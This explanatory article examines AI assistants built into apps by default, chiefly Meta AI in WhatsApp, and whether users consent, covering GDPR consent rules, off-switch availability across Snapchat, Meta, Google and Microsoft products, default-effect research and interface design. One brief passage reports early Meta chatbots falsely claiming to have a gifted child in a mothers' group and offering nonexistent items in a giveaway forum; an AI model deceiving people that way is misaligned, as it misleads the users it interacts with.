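# AI assistants switched on by default and user consent to interacting with them

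## What does it mean to consent to interacting with an AI model?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text or makes images when a person asks it to in ordinary language. It runs on an AI model, usually a large language model trained on a very large amount of text. Some people seek out an assistant, while others come across one because a company has added it to a messaging app, search engine or office program they already had, often switched on by default. Designers, regulators and courts are now considering whether those people know they are dealing with AI and whether they have agreed to it.

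WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, is a clear example. In spring 2025, Meta resumed the release of its assistant, Meta AI, across 41 European countries after halting it over regulatory concerns, according to Computing's *Meta rolls out AI on WhatsApp in Europe*. Users found a blue circle at the bottom right of their list of chats and a search bar with the words "Ask Meta AI or Search", and they could not remove either. WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional", as the BBC reported in *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*. By 24 April, DailyAI's *WhatsApp users angry over "optional" Meta AI that can't be turned off* (2025) had covered users' complaints. In a March 2026 video caption, WhatsApp (2026) still told users that using Meta AI is "always optional", that they cannot turn it off, and that the chat stays visible even if they never open it. Medina (2026), in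 *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp*, checked WhatsApp's help pages in November 2026 and still found no way to remove it.

Meta AI in WhatsApp is an embedded assistant, meaning an AI chatbot or feature that a company places inside a product people already use for something else. A standalone chatbot, such as the ChatGPT app, is a separate service that people have to find and open. Meta added its assistant by default-on integration, which means the feature is present or active in an existing product unless the user acts against it. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature stays on until the user turns it off. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, was opt-in in iOS 18.1 and opt-out in iOS 18.3, as Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) note in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*. An off switch is a setting that removes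 or disables the AI feature while the rest of the product keeps working. WhatsApp has no off switch for Meta AI, so its users cannot opt out and can only leave the assistant unused.

### Four things a person might agree to

"Optional" here means that people can choose whether to use the assistant. A WhatsApp user might agree or object to at least four different things, and agreeing to one does not mean agreeing to the others.

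One is the presence of the feature, that is, the circle and the prompt in the search bar. WhatsApp asked nobody about this.

Another kind of interaction is typing a question to the model and reading its answer. Most people who do this mean to, but some may not, because the same search bar is used to find chats and to ask the assistant questions. Medina advises readers who type a friend's name there to make sure they pick the chat and not the Meta AI suggestion.

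Agreeing to use an assistant is also different from agreeing to let the company use one's data. Meta keeps its own copy of what people send to the assistant, and in November 2024 WhatsApp showed first-time users a screen saying that Meta "may use your AI messages to improve AI quality". Someone can want a recipe from a chatbot and not want to help train it. Knodel and colleagues therefore suggest that services ask people separately whether they want to use an AI feature and whether that use can be used for training.

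The fourth is other people bringing the model into a shared chat. Any member of a WhatsApp group can type "@Meta AI" and ask the assistant a question in front of everyone, without the others' agreement. WhatsApp acknowledges on its privacy page that "only you or a group participant" can start an exchange and that Meta then receives what "you or others" send. In September 2026 some users reported on Reddit that tagging the assistant in groups had stopped working, but WhatsApp had not confirmed any change, according to The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026). The help pages that Medina consulted two months later still described the function.

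### The conditions of valid consent

The theory of informed consent comes largely from medicine. For most of its history, the profession expected doctors to decide and patients to comply, and the Hippocratic tradition advised physicians to conceal most things from the sick. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe how that changed after the Second World War, with the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, and how writers on bioethics since the 1970s have settled on three requirements: the patient must have the capacity to decide, receive adequate information, and choose voluntarily. In the best-known philosophical account, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that a person gives informed consent by authorising something intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influence from others. They distinguish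 this from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, as when a patient signs a hospital form without understanding it. Similarly, a person can tap "Continue" without having decided to use an AI assistant.

For personal data, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The "data subject" is the person whom the data concern. Article 7 adds duties for the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must be able to prove that the person consented, and must keep a written request for consent plainly worded and distinct from other matters. It must let people withdraw at any time, as easily as they agreed,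 and tell them before they consent that they can withdraw. In judging whether consent was free, authorities must also pay close attention to whether the company made a service conditional on consent to the use of data that the service does not need.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, spelled out what this means in practice in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Together with the medical tradition, the guidelines yield five conditions:

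- **Information.** The person learns, at a minimum, who is asking, for what purposes, which data are involved, and that they can withdraw.
- **Understanding.** An average person, and not only a lawyer, can follow the explanation. A company may not bury it in its general terms.
- **Voluntariness.** Refusing costs the person nothing that matters. The Board's example of failure is a photo-editing app that will not run unless users share their location for advertising.
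- **Specificity.** Each purpose gets its own agreement, which guards against a company gradually widening what it does with the data.
- **Withdrawal.** Getting out is as easy as getting in. A ticket seller that collects consent with one click, and accepts withdrawal only by telephone in office hours, breaks the rule.

Agreement that meets all five conditions is meaningful consent. Knodel and colleagues point out that many scholars regard meaningful consent as a fiction in online services, where hardly anyone reads the notices, and some critics conclude that consent is the wrong tool altogether. The five conditions are still useful for judging whether someone has agreed to something.

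Articles 4(11) and 7 of the GDPR cover consent to the processing of personal data, so they do not settle whether a company may put a button in an app, or whether a person wanted to talk to a machine. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company that relies on a different ground, such as its own "legitimate interests", does not have to meet Article 7, so it has not necessarily broken the law if its users never consented.

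### Why continued use is weak evidence of agreement

Continuing to use an app after an assistant appears in it does not show that a person accepts the assistant, even if hundreds of millions of people do so. For consent to the use of data, the Board says that silence, inactivity or "merely proceeding with a service" does not indicate a choice. Apart from the law, staying is evidence of agreement only to the extent that people who disagreed would have left. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of users who welcome the assistant stay on WhatsApp, and that 90% of those who object also stay, because their relatives are there. Learning that a user has stayed should then multiply the odds that they welcome the assistant by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

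Messaging apps come close to this situation because their value depends on who else uses them. A person can switch search engines alone, but to leave WhatsApp without losing anything, they would have to bring their family group, football team and parents' committee with them. Knodel and colleagues argue more generally that people have no real choice between services that become more valuable with each new user, and that rival services often have similar terms anyway.

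The inference is even weaker where an employer or a school relies on the app. The Board considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse an employer's request, and accepts their consent only where refusal has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew works in an office, and staff who do not want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until the filming ends. Similarly, a school may ask pupils for permission to print their photographs as long as those who refuse are not denied teaching or services. An employee whose shift rota is sent to a WhatsApp group has no equivalent alternative.

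The Board does not allow a company to defend its request for consent by pointing to a competitor's service, partly because the user's freedom would then depend on what the competitor offers. The availability of other messaging apps is more relevant as evidence of whether a user does in fact consent. If someone has few contacts on WhatsApp and a good substitute on the same phone, staying is some evidence that they do.

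### The view that an unused button needs no consent

WhatsApp's position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The user has to act first, by opening a chat with the assistant or sending it a message. Someone who never does so can keep using the app as before, and WhatsApp says Meta AI "knows nothing" about them. Their personal messages remain end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a conversation can read them, not the company. Medina, who is no advocate for Meta, agrees that having the assistant in the app does not give it access to anyone's chats. WhatsApp compares the button to Channels and Status, which users also cannot remove, and few people think a software company needs permission for each new icon. On this view, opening the assistant is consent, and it is clearer consent than most websites get.

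This argument largely succeeds for the mere presence of the button. Pistilli and Trevelin describe consent as a gateway that gives others access to something otherwise protected, such as a person's data, voice or image. An icon on a screen gives no such access. A user who resents it is objecting to a lack of control over a tool they depend on, and an off switch would address that better than a consent form.

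The argument has two limits. First, the comparison with Status fails in group chats. WhatsApp states that Statuses are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta cannot read what a friend posts there, but a friend who tags the assistant in a group may send Meta other people's words. Second, there can be pressure even when use is optional. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* draws on a European Commission decision about Facebook Marketplace. The case concerned tying, in which a company bundles a product that customers need with a second one they did not ask for. The Commission held that coercion is possible even if customers need not use the second product. This competition rule does not prove that anyone's consent was invalid, but it shows that "nobody has to press it" is not a complete answer in every branch of law.

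### The WhatsApp case, condition by condition

WhatsApp informs users well about the exchange itself. Before a user's first question, it shows a long message explaining what Meta AI is, calling it optional, and stating that it "can only read messages people share with it". Meta also warns people not to share anything they do not want the AI "to retain and use". Whether this tells users enough about data depends on what Meta actually uses the data for and how fully it discloses those purposes. In a group, the person who tags the assistant will have received the first-use message, but a member who has never opened the assistant may have had no notice at all.

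Users could seriously misunderstand what they are consenting to when they message Meta AI in WhatsApp. WhatsApp's 2024 wording promised that "personal messages" stay private and never go to Meta. Knodel and colleagues argue that many users would count a question typed into WhatsApp as a personal message and assume that encryption protects it. They would have preferred a plain statement that messages in this chat go to Meta without that protection. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, similarly told the BBC that in a conversation with Meta AI, "one of the ends is Meta, not your friend". Finding out how many people actually make this mistake would take surveys and experiments.

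*Voluntariness.* An adult who opens the assistant out of curiosity does so freely, and WhatsApp does not require users to talk to Meta AI in order to send messages, which counts in its favour under Article 7(4). But users had no choice about whether the button appeared. Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting WhatsApp introduced in April 2025, lets users block the assistant in a particular chat, as Heise's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* explains. By default, anyone in the chat can turn the setting on or off, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, so a member who wants to keep the assistant out of a shared chat depends on everyone else leaving the setting on.

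The *specificity* condition fails if WhatsApp treats joining the service as agreement to the assistant. People who installed the app years ago to write to their families agreed to a messaging service, and Knodel and colleagues insist that consent to messaging must not count as consent to an added AI feature. Opening the assistant is a much more specific act, but a single tap on "send" both starts the exchange and hands over the data. Where a company relies on consent, the Board wants separate agreement for separate purposes.

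*Withdrawal.* Users can stop talking to the assistant at any moment, but they cannot remove it, and they can only partly withdraw their data. Medina explains that deleting the chat clears it only from the user's own phone. To erase Meta's copy, the user has to send the command "/reset-ai" in that chat, or "/reset-all-ais" to erase every conversation with the assistant, including those in groups. This takes seconds, but only for users who know the commands. Neither command obviously helps someone whose photograph another group member shared with the assistant, since that person may never learn of it. If Meta has already trained a model on the material, withdrawal comes too late, because Pistilli and Trevelin judge that removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is close to impossible at scale.

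## How did AI assistants come to be built into messaging apps, and which can be switched off?

Snapchat gave all its users an AI chatbot in April 2023. Meta placed its own in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and X added assistants to email, office software and a social network over the same period. The companies differ most in how much control they give users over the assistants. By late 2026, someone with a personal Microsoft account could disable Copilot in Word, and a Snapchat user could clear My AI from the chat list at no cost. Deleting a conversation with Meta AI in WhatsApp did not remove its button.

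### Snapchat's My AI

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT technology, began as an opt-in feature. Snap launched it in February 2023 for paying Snapchat+ subscribers, who had to visit the bot's profile and add it as a friend before they could chat, as Search Engine Journal explained that March. On 19 April, Fortune (2023) reported that Snap was making the bot available to everyone. Snap then put My AI at the top of every user's chat list, above their friends, so nobody had to add it.

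Snapchat users had to pay to remove My AI. Dexerto's *How to delete My AI on Snapchat* quotes Snapchat's site, which listed "the ability to unpin or remove My AI" among the benefits of Snapchat+. Android Authority gave the US price as $3.99 a month and remarked that one would expect a subscription to add such a feature, not take it away. Snap had therefore already built a control for removing the bot but withheld it from most users.

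Social Media Today later reported that Snap was testing a version that would drop My AI from the chat list of people who had never used it. The outlet doubted that many others would remove the bot, since more than 500 million of Snapchat's 900 million monthly users had tried it. That figure is weak evidence of how many wanted it permanently at the top of the list, because it includes people who sent one message out of curiosity.

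By May 2026 free users could press and hold the conversation and either unpin it, so that it sorted by date like any other chat, or clear it from the list, according to fone.tips' *How to Remove My AI From Snapchat (Free or Plus 2026)*. Techpoint Africa describes the same options. A cleared chat comes back if the user messages the bot again, whereas the subscribers' setting hides it until they change it back. For a person who never wants to talk to My AI, clearing the chat is almost the same as turning My AI off, but it does not erase anything the bot has stored. To erase that data, the user has to find a separate "Delete My AI Data" command, and Snap may take up to 30 days to carry it out.

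### Meta AI in four apps

Meta AI launched in September 2023, and WhatsApp tested it with a limited number of users for about six months. Meta released it widely on 18 April 2024. WhatsApp's *More ways to use Meta AI now available for more people* (2024) lists 13 countries beyond the United States where the assistant was available in English, including Canada, Nigeria, Pakistan and Australia. Meta's *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024) describes where users would find it across four of Meta's apps: in chats, in the search bar, and in the Facebook feed, where they could ask about a post without leaving it.

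Placing the assistant in the search bar mattered most, because people already used the bar to find friends and old conversations. WhatsApp told users that Meta AI would offer suggestions when they started typing. On Messenger, the assistant also appeared at the top of the chat list.

Users soon asked how to get rid of Meta AI. In *Meta AI can answer search queries and recommend a cocktail bar*, Ortutay (2024) found no single off button in any of the four apps. Facebook and Instagram let people mute the assistant for 15 minutes, for longer, or until they changed the setting, but the logo stayed in the search bar and tapping it still opened Meta AI. Facebook users could not disable the panel under posts. The most reliable way to avoid the assistant was to use mbasic.facebook.com, a stripped-down site that Facebook kept for older phones and slow connections. iGeeksBlog's *How to Turn Off Meta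 AI on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Facebook* describes similar muting steps for Messenger, where the assistant had its own tab by then.

Meta announced its assistant's European release, which also covered 21 overseas territories, in *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (March 2025), and blamed the late arrival on the region's "complex regulatory system". European users at first got a narrower product than Americans, a text chat in six languages. Group members could call on the assistant by tagging it, first on WhatsApp and later on Messenger and Instagram. Gulf News' *WhatsApp* subsequently reported that Messenger users could tag it in any existing conversation.

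Since then WhatsApp has tested making the assistant more prominent in the app. In one iPhone test, a Meta AI tab replaced the Communities tab in the main menu, according to WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's trial versions. In November 2026, a test version for Android let people keep several separate conversations with Meta AI in the chat list, each with its own name and picture, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026).

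### Google, X and Microsoft

Google announced in February 2024 that people could chat with its Gemini model inside Google Messages, its texting app for Android. The user had to start the conversation. In Gmail, Google first offered Gemini's drafting and summarising tools only to paying customers, and in May 2025 it began placing automatic summaries above long threads in the mobile app. X gave its chatbot Grok to subscribers on its most expensive plan in December 2023 and to everyone else a year later. Snap had also released its chatbot to subscribers first. People could open Grok from the app's menu or tag it under a public post, where every reader saw the answer.

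Microsoft put Copilot into Windows 11 in September 2023, into its office programs for businesses that November, and into the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365 in January 2025. Its controls are the most complete of those described here, though they take some effort to find. Windows 11 users can uninstall the Copilot app like any other program, according to Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, published by the British consumer group Which? in October 2026. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, a person with a personal account can untick a box marked "Enable Copilot". The box works for one program on one device, so someone who uses all three programs on two computers has to untick it six times. People with a work or school account may not see the option, because their organisation decides.

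Microsoft also changed a default under pressure. Its Recall feature, which saves snapshots of what a person does on certain Windows computers, was always on at first, according to the BBC's report on WhatsApp, and Microsoft let people disable it after a backlash. By October 2026 it was opt-in. Morgan still warns that people can easily agree to it during setup without realising what it does.

### Features that wait and features that act

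WhatsApp's claim that Meta AI is optional depends on the assistant doing nothing until somebody writes to it. The chat window, My AI and Side Chat all work this way. Side Chat, a panel WhatsApp began testing in June 2026, lets a person ask Meta AI about the conversation on the screen, and WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* stresses that it opens only when the user asks for it. In a group, the assistant also does nothing until prompted, but any member can prompt it.

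Other features run without a request:

- **Search suggestions.** European WhatsApp users who looked for a chat or a contact in 2025 met AI-generated suggestions on the way, as Computing reported.
- **Panels under posts.** Facebook showed Meta AI under almost every post in the feed, by iGeeksBlog's account.
- **Summaries and drafting help.** Gmail's summary cards appear above a thread before the reader has asked for one, and Copilot in Outlook offers suggestions while a person is writing.
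- **Replies from businesses.** Meta tells users that a company they write to may use its AI to answer them. Meta labels these replies as generated by AI, but the customer set out to reach a shop and did not call up an assistant.

Ortutay recounts that one early chatbot in Meta's apps joined a Facebook group for mothers and claimed to have a gifted child, and that another offered nonexistent items to members of a giveaway forum.

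Users can avoid a chat window by not opening it, but a suggestion or summary is already on the screen before they can decline it. Without an off switch, users have no way to refuse suggestions and summaries.

WhatsApp accepts this reasoning for one of its own features, a tool that summarizes unread messages. *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) introduced the tool as optional and "off by default". Asking first makes sense because the tool reads what friends have written, even though WhatsApp runs it through Private Processing, a system meant to keep the messages unreadable to Meta. Members can use the group tag from the start, however, and WABetaInfo notes that Private Processing does not cover it.

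### What people can switch off

The table lists the controls in Snapchat's, Meta's and Microsoft's products. The last column gives the date of each description, which matters most for Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, where Meta may have moved or renamed settings since.

| Feature | How a user meets it | At the start | What the user can do | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My AI in Snapchat | Chat at the top of the chat list | On | Unpin or clear it for free; hide it in settings with Snapchat+ | fone.tips, May 2026 |
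| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Round button, search bar, tag in groups | On | Delete chats and Meta's copy of them; no off switch | Medina, November 2026 |
| Message Summaries in WhatsApp | Summary of unread messages | Off | Leave it off | WhatsApp, October 2025 |
| Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram | Search bar; on Facebook also under posts | On | Mute it; the logo may remain; no off switch | Ortutay, May 2024 |
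| Meta AI in Messenger | Chat list, search bar, later a tab | On | Mute it; no off switch | Ortutay, May 2024; iGeeksBlog, undated |
| Copilot app in Windows 11 | Varies with the computer and version | Usually present | Uninstall it | Morgan, October 2026 |
| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Buttons in the program | On | Untick a box in each program on each device (personal accounts) | Morgan, October 2026 |
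| Copilot in Outlook | Summaries, drafts, writing suggestions | On | Switch it off in settings | Morgan, October 2026 |
| Recall in Windows 11 | Saved snapshots of activity | Off | Turn it off again and delete snapshots | Morgan, October 2026 |

WhatsApp offers some partial controls. Advanced Chat Privacy blocks Meta AI in a single chat and also stops members from exporting the conversation or saving its photos automatically. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) recommended it for groups whose members do not all know each other well, such as a health support group. Deeplinks' *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does* (2025) corrected a viral post that falsely claimed Meta's AI could read people's private conversations unless they turned the setting on. Since September 2026, parents have also been able to place extra restrictions on Meta AI in teenagers' accounts,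 according to Mendes's *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* (2026).

Some people have tried installing a version of WhatsApp from before the assistant was added. apd.cat's *WhatsApp integrates Meta AI in Catalonia without option to deactivate it* (2026) advises against this because old versions lack security fixes and WhatsApp may block accounts that use unauthorised versions.

The September 2026 reports that the group tag had stopped working are poor evidence that WhatsApp removed it. The company had not confirmed any change at the time, and its help pages still described the tag in November. Some users thought WhatsApp had withdrawn the tag because of encryption concerns, but The News International suggested more ordinary causes. Another group member might have switched on Advanced Chat Privacy, which can look like a removal to anyone who doesn't know about the setting.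 The affected users might also have had an outdated version of the app, or lived in a region that WhatsApp was treating differently.

### Why the companies built them in, and why some cannot be removed

Meta's stated reason is convenience. In 2024 it told users that they could get things done "without having to leave the app you're using". In 2025 it said it was using familiar messaging apps to make the assistant "accessible to everyone", free of charge. This reasoning has some merit, because many people would never look for a standalone chatbot, install it and open an account, and Meta AI gives them a capable assistant in an app they already know how to use.

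Outside observers see a commercial motive in the same fact. According to Axios' *Meta releases new AI models and updates AI assistant* (2024), Meta was betting that an assistant inside its apps would protect its advertising business, because people who get answers there have less reason to go to a rival. Kris Shrishak, the privacy adviser, accused Meta in his BBC interview of "exploiting its existing market", and suggested that the feature could be a new source of data now that authors are suing the company over its use of pirated books. There is firmer evidence of a link between chats and advertising at Snap. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, reports that Snap stores My AI conversations and uses them to personalise advertisements.

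WhatsApp has said less about why people cannot remove the assistant. Joshua Breckman, its director of international communications, said in February 2026 that Meta AI works "like any other function" of the app, apd.cat reported. A year earlier, the company had compared the assistant to Channels and Status in comments to the BBC. It also told the BBC that "giving people these options is a good thing" and that it listens to feedback.

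These reasons explain why the assistant is there, but not why someone who dislikes it must keep it, since an off switch would take nothing away from the people who use it. The difficulty can't be mainly technical, because Snap had a working control years ago and charged for it, Microsoft lets people uninstall Copilot, and WhatsApp released Message Summaries switched off. A company might have ordinary reasons for refusing, such as the cost of testing and supporting another setting, but Breckman's comparison includes none. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak member of the European Parliament, has raised the missing control with Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, and competition authorities in Italy and the EU have looked into Meta AI's place in WhatsApp.

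Some people who ask for technical help want such controls. Conor Houlihan, who advises Which? members on technical problems, told Morgan that Copilot in the Office programs is by far the AI feature they most often want to remove. Callers to a support line are not typical users, and most people may not mind the button. Hiding the assistant from people who never use it, as in Snap's test with My AI, would suit both groups. WhatsApp could do the same with its blue circle, and people who wanted the assistant could still find it by searching.

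## How do defaults and interface design affect whether people use AI features?

If WhatsApp hid the blue Meta AI circle from people who never use it, fewer people would probably try the assistant. People tend to stay with whichever option is preselected, which psychologists call the default effect. Designers can also steer people through a button's size, position and wording. Researchers have studied defaults mostly in areas like organ donation, pensions, insurance and cookie notices, and few have run experiments on AI features.

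### The default effect

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known experiment on defaults in 2003. They asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. When the state treated newcomers as donors, 82% chose to be donors, compared with 42% when it treated them as non-donors, according to *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023). Changing the answer took one click. In a third group, which saw no preselected answer, 79% agreed to donate, so the opt-in default seems to have kept many willing people from choosing to donate.

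Real donor registers differed even more. In the European countries where people had to sign up, 4% to 28% had done so. In those that presumed consent, 86% to almost 100% counted as donors because they had not objected. Actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum's review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020), also found more consent, donation and transplantation under presumed consent, but treats the default as one factor among many. Similarly, a company that adds an assistant to an app gives it to every user, but only some of them may ever talk to it.

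*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why people stay with a default. Keeping it saves effort. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, although this effect is weaker if they distrust that person or company. Finally, they may treat the default as the status quo and judge every alternative against it, so giving it up feels like a loss.

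Not all of these reasons favour an embedded assistant. Saving effort favours it where the control is hard to find or missing. The implied recommendation depends on trust, so a user who thinks Meta added the circle for its own benefit may avoid it. Long-standing WhatsApp users compare the app with the older version, which lacked Meta AI, but someone who joined in 2026 has never known the app without it.

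### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, each comparing an opt-in and an opt-out version of the same choice. Preselecting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a significant increase, ten showing no significant effect and two showing a significant decrease. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of that variation.

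In the pooled studies, defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying products and services, and smaller ones on environmental decisions. They also worked better when the design suggested that the default was recommended or was the status quo. The effort needed to switch made no detectable difference, but this is only weak evidence that effort does not matter, because two coders had to judge it from each study's design and the studies varied little in how hard switching was. Real defaults vary much more. Chile, for example, first let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. With AI features, a user may have to untick a box in Word or may have no off switch at all, and the pooled studies cannot show how much that difference matters.

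Other researchers doubt such averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a broader collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which would presumably include defaults, their corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they judged the evidence undecided. Goldstein himself co-wrote a response to the same collection with Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. Two blogs on research methods, Data Colada and Replication Index (in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, 2026), object to pooling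 such different studies at all, because the average does not give the effect of any particular intervention.

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias in the research on defaults. They concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but cautioned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated two classic experiments on defaults with 1,920 Americans. The default again affected choices about organ donation. The other experiment asked people who had answered a health questionnaire whether they wanted to hear about further surveys, and this time the preselected answer made no detectable difference. However, more people agreed when the option read "Notify me" than when it read "Do NOT notify me". The survey request is more like the small, low-stakes requests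 that apps make than the organ donation question is, so a default could have a large effect on the use of an AI feature or almost none, and only a test of that feature would settle it.

### What happens when the user does nothing

A default determines what happens to people who take no action. Someone who ignores the Meta AI chat does not use the model, so the default effect alone would predict that most people never open it. Turning an assistant on by default can still increase use, because trying it takes little effort and the button reminds people every day that the assistant is there.

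People who do nothing still get AI summaries and suggestions that appear unprompted. The default effect therefore applies more directly to these features than to a chat window.

Some people do not use AI at work even when they have it. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), researchers randomly gave some workers at large firms licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot and compared them with colleagues who had none. On average, 38% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in a given week, but this ranged from 9% to 75% across firms. The experiment tested the effect of access to Copilot, not of having it on or off by default.

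Training on user data is another default. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Many people who objected to companies training models on their data said opting out was difficult because the process was needlessly obscure or updates had reset their settings. The posts cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected posts about harms and Reddit users are younger, more often male and more highly educated than the general public.

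### Refusing AI training: evidence from websites

Websites provide a recent comparison between AI settings that are on by default and those that people must switch on. A site can carry a machine-readable request that AI developers not train on its content, and EU copyright law recognises these requests. They are usually in robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect. Many site owners don't write this file themselves because the company that runs their online shop or hosts their site does it for them.

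In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. He matched their files against companies' templates to work out whether a company or a site owner had set each refusal of AI training. Where a company's template refused by default, the refusal appeared on 60% to 95% of that company's sites, with 95.2% for IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, and 60% to 67% for Shoptet, a platform widely used by Czech and Slovak shops. Where owners had to switch the refusal on, as with Cloudflare and Squarespace, it appeared on at most 2.1% of sites.

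The pattern fits the default effect, but Lawenda reports associations and does not claim to show causation. The companies' customers may differ in how much they mind AI training, and some may want AI search tools to find them, but these differences would have to be very large to explain such a wide gap. Archived copies show that the refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops between August and September 2026, which suggests that the platform made the change, not 23 separate owners.

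Lawenda studies website owners, not people chatting with an assistant, and the default he examines works against AI developers, whereas default-on integration favours them. He calls the result "delegated consent", a signal that a platform sets for its users. Either kind of default is weak evidence of what people want if they have never seen the setting, whether it registers a shop owner's refusal or leaves a user's training setting on.

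### Cookie notices

Researchers have studied responses to consent screens most closely with cookie notices, the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking. According to Lawenda's summary of this work, field studies by Utz and colleagues (2019) found that preselected options, nudging and a notice's position all change how visitors respond. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that most notices from consent management platforms, which supply websites with ready-made banners, fail minimal legal requirements. Matte and colleagues (2020) found that some of these platforms record consent before the visitor makes a choice.

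WhatsApp's closest equivalent to a cookie notice is the screen that appears before someone's first question to Meta AI. It also interrupts people who want to do something else, and they can get past it with a tap. The cookie research therefore gives reason to doubt that people who tap "Continue" have made a considered decision about their data. It is weaker evidence about whether people will start using the assistant, because a cookie notice gets in the way of the page, while a WhatsApp user can ignore the blue circle indefinitely.

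### How interfaces steer people towards AI

Deceptive design patterns, or dark patterns, are interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) examined whether the ways companies promote AI features fit existing categories of these patterns. Over four months from September 2024, they collected screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in software that had previously worked without generative AI. They also asked colleagues, friends and relatives for examples, and posted open calls on Mastodon. In total they gathered 90 examples from 53 products, including software from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe.

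The researchers grouped the examples using tags such as "takes up space" and "unremovable", then rechecked the whole collection to see whether they could apply the tags reliably. They then compared the groups with an ontology, or structured classification, of deceptive patterns that Gray and colleagues published in 2024 to give lawmakers and academics a shared vocabulary.

| What the design does | Examples | Matching pattern in Gray's ontology |
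|---|---|---|
| Makes AI features prominent | Acrobat Reader offers the same assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar and several other places; Photoshop promotes its AI tool in a pop-up, then again in a tooltip | Visual prominence; nagging |
| Gives them a privileged place | Snapchat kept My AI above all other conversations | False hierarchy |
| Interferes with other uses | In the note-taking app Notion, the space bar opens the assistant; the search engine Qwant put its web results below a large AI answer | Adding steps |
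| Activates them by default | The sports app Strava added AI comments to workouts with no way to turn them off | Bad defaults |
| Presents AI as magic or as a helpful colleague | Spark icons and mauve colour gradients; names such as Copilot and Companion | Emotional or sensory manipulation |

The wording of an interface matters too. Notion adds an AI summary field to new databases, which users can "ignore" but not "delete" as they can other fields. Other products let people decline only with phrases such as "maybe later", which implies that they will eventually accept. Beignon and colleagues argue that the language of magic also hides weaknesses. Qwant called its AI answer a "flash" response, although it appeared long after the ordinary web results.

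Beignon and colleagues warn that their collection of patterns is not representative. It reflects the software they use every day, most of it American, so they give no counts or percentages. They object to companies using their power over people's everyday software to push them into using AI, but they do not claim that the companies meant to cause harm. They acknowledge that the word "deceptive" fits imperfectly, since users know they are using AI and suffer no immediate damage such as an accidental purchase.

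The researchers are concerned about AI's environmental impact, so they call some defaults "bad" partly because those defaults lead people to use more energy. Someone who finds the feature useful may disagree. A company also has to make a new feature visible somehow, or nobody will discover it. The criticism is strongest where the design makes an existing task harder for people who do not want AI, as with Notion's space bar. But the researchers studied interfaces, not behaviour, so they cannot say how much any of these designs increases use.

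### One search in WhatsApp

WhatsApp's search bar, which takes prompts for Meta AI as well as searches for chats, is among the examples that Beignon and colleagues collected.

Someone looking for a friend's message about a hospital appointment might search a messaging app for the friend's name and the word "hospital". The app may show suggestions from Meta AI alongside the matching chats, so the person has to check which results are conversations and which lead to the assistant. If they tap a suggestion by mistake, they open a conversation with Meta AI, and the words they typed to find a private message may be sent to Meta as a question.

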